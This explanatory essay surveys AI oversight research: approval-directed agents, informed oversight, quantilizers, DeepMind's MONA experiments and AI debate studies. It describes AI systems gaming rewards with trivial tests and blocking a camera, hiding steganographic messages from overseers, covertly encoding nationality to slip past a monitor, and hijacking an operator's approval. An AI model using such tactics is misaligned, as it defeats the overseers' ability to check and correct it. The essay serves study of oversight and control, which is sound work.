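A is trained only on the occasions when somebody gives a score, so it should learn to choose as if the operator were about to look. Christiano thought people could already code this, though he expected existing learning methods to handle it badly.

This differs from plan review because most actions are never checked. If the system takes a million actions, about 990,000 go ahead without a check, and the operator sees only the challenged part of the remainder. Her reviews train the system but would probably not stop one particular disaster. The two arrangements can be combined, and the 2014 essay recommends that in high-stakes settings the agent sometimes consult the real Hugh even if it correctly predicts what he wants.

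Christiano named three conditions for the procedure to succeed:

- **Explicability:** the AI can explain why an action is right nearly as well as it can choose the action.
- **Efficacy:** with help from other agents, the operator can judge the explanation as if she were as smart as they are.
- **Soundness:** the AI cannot learn to win approval by undermining the evaluation.

They correspond closely to the 2012 objections about reports, competence and selection. Christiano's design still faced those objections, but researchers could now build small versions of it and look for where they fail. He expected explanations to be hard even for modest systems. For example, training a drone on how well it flies seems much easier than having it justify each motor command to a person.

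### Whether the agent would exploit Hugh's mistakes

An agent that picks the action with the highest expected rating is searching directly for a favourable human reaction, so the selection argument applies to it. Christiano acknowledges in his 2014 essay that Hugh might give a high rating to an action he doesn't understand, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take that action.

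His answer was to apply approval inside the agent as well, so that it would choose each step of its own reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step. Hugh would not approve of a search for gaps in his judgement, so the agent would not search for them. A reader of the essay replied that this only moves Hugh's errors down a level, since he can also misjudge a step of reasoning. The reply seems right, but a single small step leaves less room for a misleading story than a long plan does. However, Hugh then has to work out where the small step leads.

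Christiano had limited confidence in the safeguards. An earlier version of the procedure passed the output of A and B through a slightly less intelligent filter before the operator saw it. He removed the filter after concluding that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, and wrote that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

Christiano also distinguished between attacks that people can recover from and those they can't. If A tells a lie, B or another assistant can rebut it. If A threatens the operator, or takes over her computer and registers an approval, the rebuttal may never reach her. Operators can find and fix weaknesses by running the evaluation, but only where they can tolerate a few failures first. He was unsure how well the design would hold up once AI systems were much more intelligent than their users, and for those systems he offered a research programme rather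 than an answer to the objections against human approval.

### Why a cleverer overseer can still be fooled

Christiano wrote in 2016 about informed oversight, the problem of giving an overseer enough information about how an output was produced to judge it correctly. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a program that learns from human novels and has to write an original one.

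Even a program far less intelligent than its reader can copy an existing novel and reword it just enough to defeat a search. Anyone who compared the two books would notice, but the reader doesn't know which book to check. If the program had learned from 100,000 novels and each comparison took an hour, checking them all would take more than 11 years of nonstop work. The reader's intelligence helps very little here, because the reader needs to know how the program produced the text.

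More time doesn't always help the overseer either. Suppose a program makes pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in the last digits of the colour values, which would otherwise be random. Without the recipient's secret key, even an overseer more intelligent than the program has no effective way to tell a message from noise.

Christiano suggested training a system to produce a report along with each action. For a novel, the report could list the books that the story copies or refers to, so the reader would compare it with a few books instead of 100,000. The training has to reward informative reports even when they lower the action's score, because otherwise the system would do better by omitting a book it had plagiarized.

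This makes a confession easy to check, but it doesn't make it easy to confirm that the list is complete. An overseer who can't find the missing book also can't tell that the report deserves a bad score. Another problem, Taylor and colleagues point out, is that nobody knows what form the reports should take. A list of books can expose plagiarism, but it won't expose hidden messages or an offence the designers never considered.

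### Training with few human evaluations

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was written by Dario Amodei, Christiano and others. One of the problems it describes is scalable oversight, which is how to train a system when a full human evaluation takes too much time or money to do often.

Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a phone that somebody has dropped. Asking people whether they have lost anything is a good check, but nobody wants to be asked about every object. The researchers proposed studying systems that act all the time but learn their true score on only a small fraction of occasions. Such a system could use those occasions to learn which easily observed signals predict the true score, and rely on the predictions the rest of the time.

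Taylor and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight, which deals with feedback that is hard to obtain, from informed oversight, which deals with systems that are complex and may be deceptive, even if feedback is easy to obtain. People with unlimited patience could train the cleaning robot by answering every question, but they still couldn't read the messages in the cat pictures.

Developers have since used predicted human judgements on a large scale in RLHF reward models. This solved much of the problem of human approval taking too much time. But a reward model copies the weaknesses of the people it learned from, so it does not by itself improve their judgement.

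### Taylor's quantilizer

Another way to weaken the selection argument is to have the AI search less hard. An AI that only imitated people would not look for gaps in a reviewer's judgement unless people did. Christiano considered this option. Imitation is least useful, however, for tasks people can't already do.

Taylor's quantilizer is a compromise between imitating people and looking for the best plan. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary process. This might be, for example, the probability that a person would propose each plan. The designer also chooses a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of the base distribution, and picks at random from the actions that remain, weighted by their base probabilities.

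Suppose the base distribution contains a million equally likely plans and *q* is 0.01. The quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 plans with the highest scores. Each of those plans has a one in 10,000 chance of being picked, which is 100 times its one in a million chance under the base distribution, and every other plan has no chance.

The same reasoning works for any base distribution. Write *B*(*a*) for the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The top group has a total probability of *q* in the base distribution, and the quantilizer scales this up to 1 by dividing by *q*. So for every action,

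*Q*(*a*) ≤ *B*(*a*) / *q*.

Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that an action does, with zero for a harmless one. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the base distribution.

Suppose that one ordinary plan in a million is harmful yet would pass review. With *q* = 0.01, the chance of picking such a plan is at most one in 10,000. This holds even if these plans are so persuasive that they rank above all others, in which case a search for the single best plan would always pick one.

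Nobody has to know what the harmful plans look like or which mistakes the reviewer makes. Taylor also proved that no other method can achieve a higher expected score with the same protection. If a method gave some action *a* a probability above *B*(*a*)/*q*, it would break the bound in the case where that action is the only harmful one. A method that keeps the bound for every possible kind of harm must therefore cap each action's probability at *B*(*a*)/*q*, and it scores highest by giving the highest-scoring actions the most probability the cap allows, as the quantilizer does.

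Safety costs usefulness. If the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve, the trade-off looks like this:

| Method | Greatest chance of picking a one-in-a-million harmful plan | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary plan (*q* = 1) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 |
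| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 4.0 |
| Best-scoring of a million plans | Certain, if it ranks first | 4.9 |

This tradeoff is acceptable for ordinary work, where more than half of the possible improvement remains at *q* = 0.01, but it is poorly suited to finding plans that people almost never think of, which Yudkowsky cared about most. The bound limits good actions as strictly as harmful ones, so if only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

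The protection also depends on the base distribution. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 is harmful and passes review, *q* = 0.01 only limits the chance of choosing such a plan to 100 times that rate, or 10%, which is too high to be useful. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Everyday actions may have enormous distant effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could multiply the expected harm by up to 100 without increasing the benefit by as much.

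Repeated decisions weaken the bound too. If a quantilizer makes two choices with *q* = 0.01, some harmful pair of choices can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as before. Taylor described a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but some sequences of trades would be the code for a dangerous AI. The example is far-fetched, but it shows why designers should apply the method to a whole plan rather than to each step.

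Human review can also weaken the guarantee if reviewers keep asking for another plan. If they approve only a tenth of the plans they see and draw again after each refusal, the plan they finally approve can be ten times as likely to be harmful, which is a chance of one in 1,000 in the example. The quantilizer still limits how many bad plans reach the reviewers, which careful reviewing cannot do.

A quantilizer will also seldom choose to build another, less restricted AI, as long as people seldom propose doing so. Armstrong had feared that a tool might make this choice. The assumption that people seldom propose it was safer in 2015 than it is now that many people build AI agents for a living.

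LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Developers often use a related method in RLHF, penalising a model for moving too far from its behaviour before that training. The penalty limits the average change but doesn't cap how much more likely a particular output can become, so it gives no guarantee like Taylor's.

### Approving one step at a time

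Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method close to Christiano's approval-directed agent. They wanted to prevent tricks that take several steps, such as disabling a check and later exploiting its absence.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to

reward now + expected later rewards.

If an action leads to a high reward ten steps later, training strengthens it even if no person understands the connection. MONA uses

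reward now + the overseer's approval now,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. An action gets no credit for a later success that the overseer did not foresee. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but mainly in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In the first experiment, a small language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Given the same feedback, the model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

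In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet hardly ever set off the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's score fell sharply, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected.

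The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Agents trained with a long enough planning horizon learned to obstruct the camera with one block and score twice, but the MONA agent did not. The researchers also added random errors to the approval. Even with large errors, they could find some planning horizon at which the agent did the task without cheating, though it was sometimes longer than MONA's single step.

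The method failed when the researchers based approval on results. In the loan experiment, they passed the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and used the success of the copy's decision as the approval. The first model soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its text, and nationality affected the decisions again. So approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on its results. Karnofsky hoped to make AI safe by learning from results. People can still use results to decide whether to keep a system, but this experiment gives a reason not to train the system directly on them.

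In these small tests, the language models took only two steps and programs supplied the approval, so the results don't show how well human overseers would do. Farquhar and colleagues also state that MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into one step. A model can still flatter its user or make a rater believe that an action will turn out well.

This limits how much MONA can help with plan review. If a reviewer approves a complete plan at once, that plan is a single step, and the selection argument applies to it in full. To benefit from MONA, people would have to divide the work into pieces they can judge accurately and approve each piece. The AI would then miss plans whose value becomes clear only at the end. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because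 the risks were still too small to justify the loss of performance.

### AI help for human judges

Single steps can still mislead the overseer, so Farquhar and colleagues want developers to combine MONA with methods that improve the overseer's judgement. Christiano's program B was an early proposal of this type. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one.

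Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models that had read a story debated a question about it for human judges who had not read it. Judges who followed a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, versus 60% for judges who had only the question. Part of the benefit came from quotations that judges could trust because a program had checked them against the story.

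In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a harder subject, COVID-19, about which their judges already had strong opinions. Judgements were about 10% more accurate when two AI systems argued opposite sides than when a single AI gave advice. The gain was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics, which suggests that debate builds on what a judge already knows more easily than it corrects false beliefs.

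Both results, which come from human judges, are encouraging. But an error rate of 12% is far too high for a plan that could do permanent harm. The questions also had known answers and two clear sides, whereas a reviewer of a large plan has to identify the points to argue about. Debate also does not protect against a fault that neither side has noticed.
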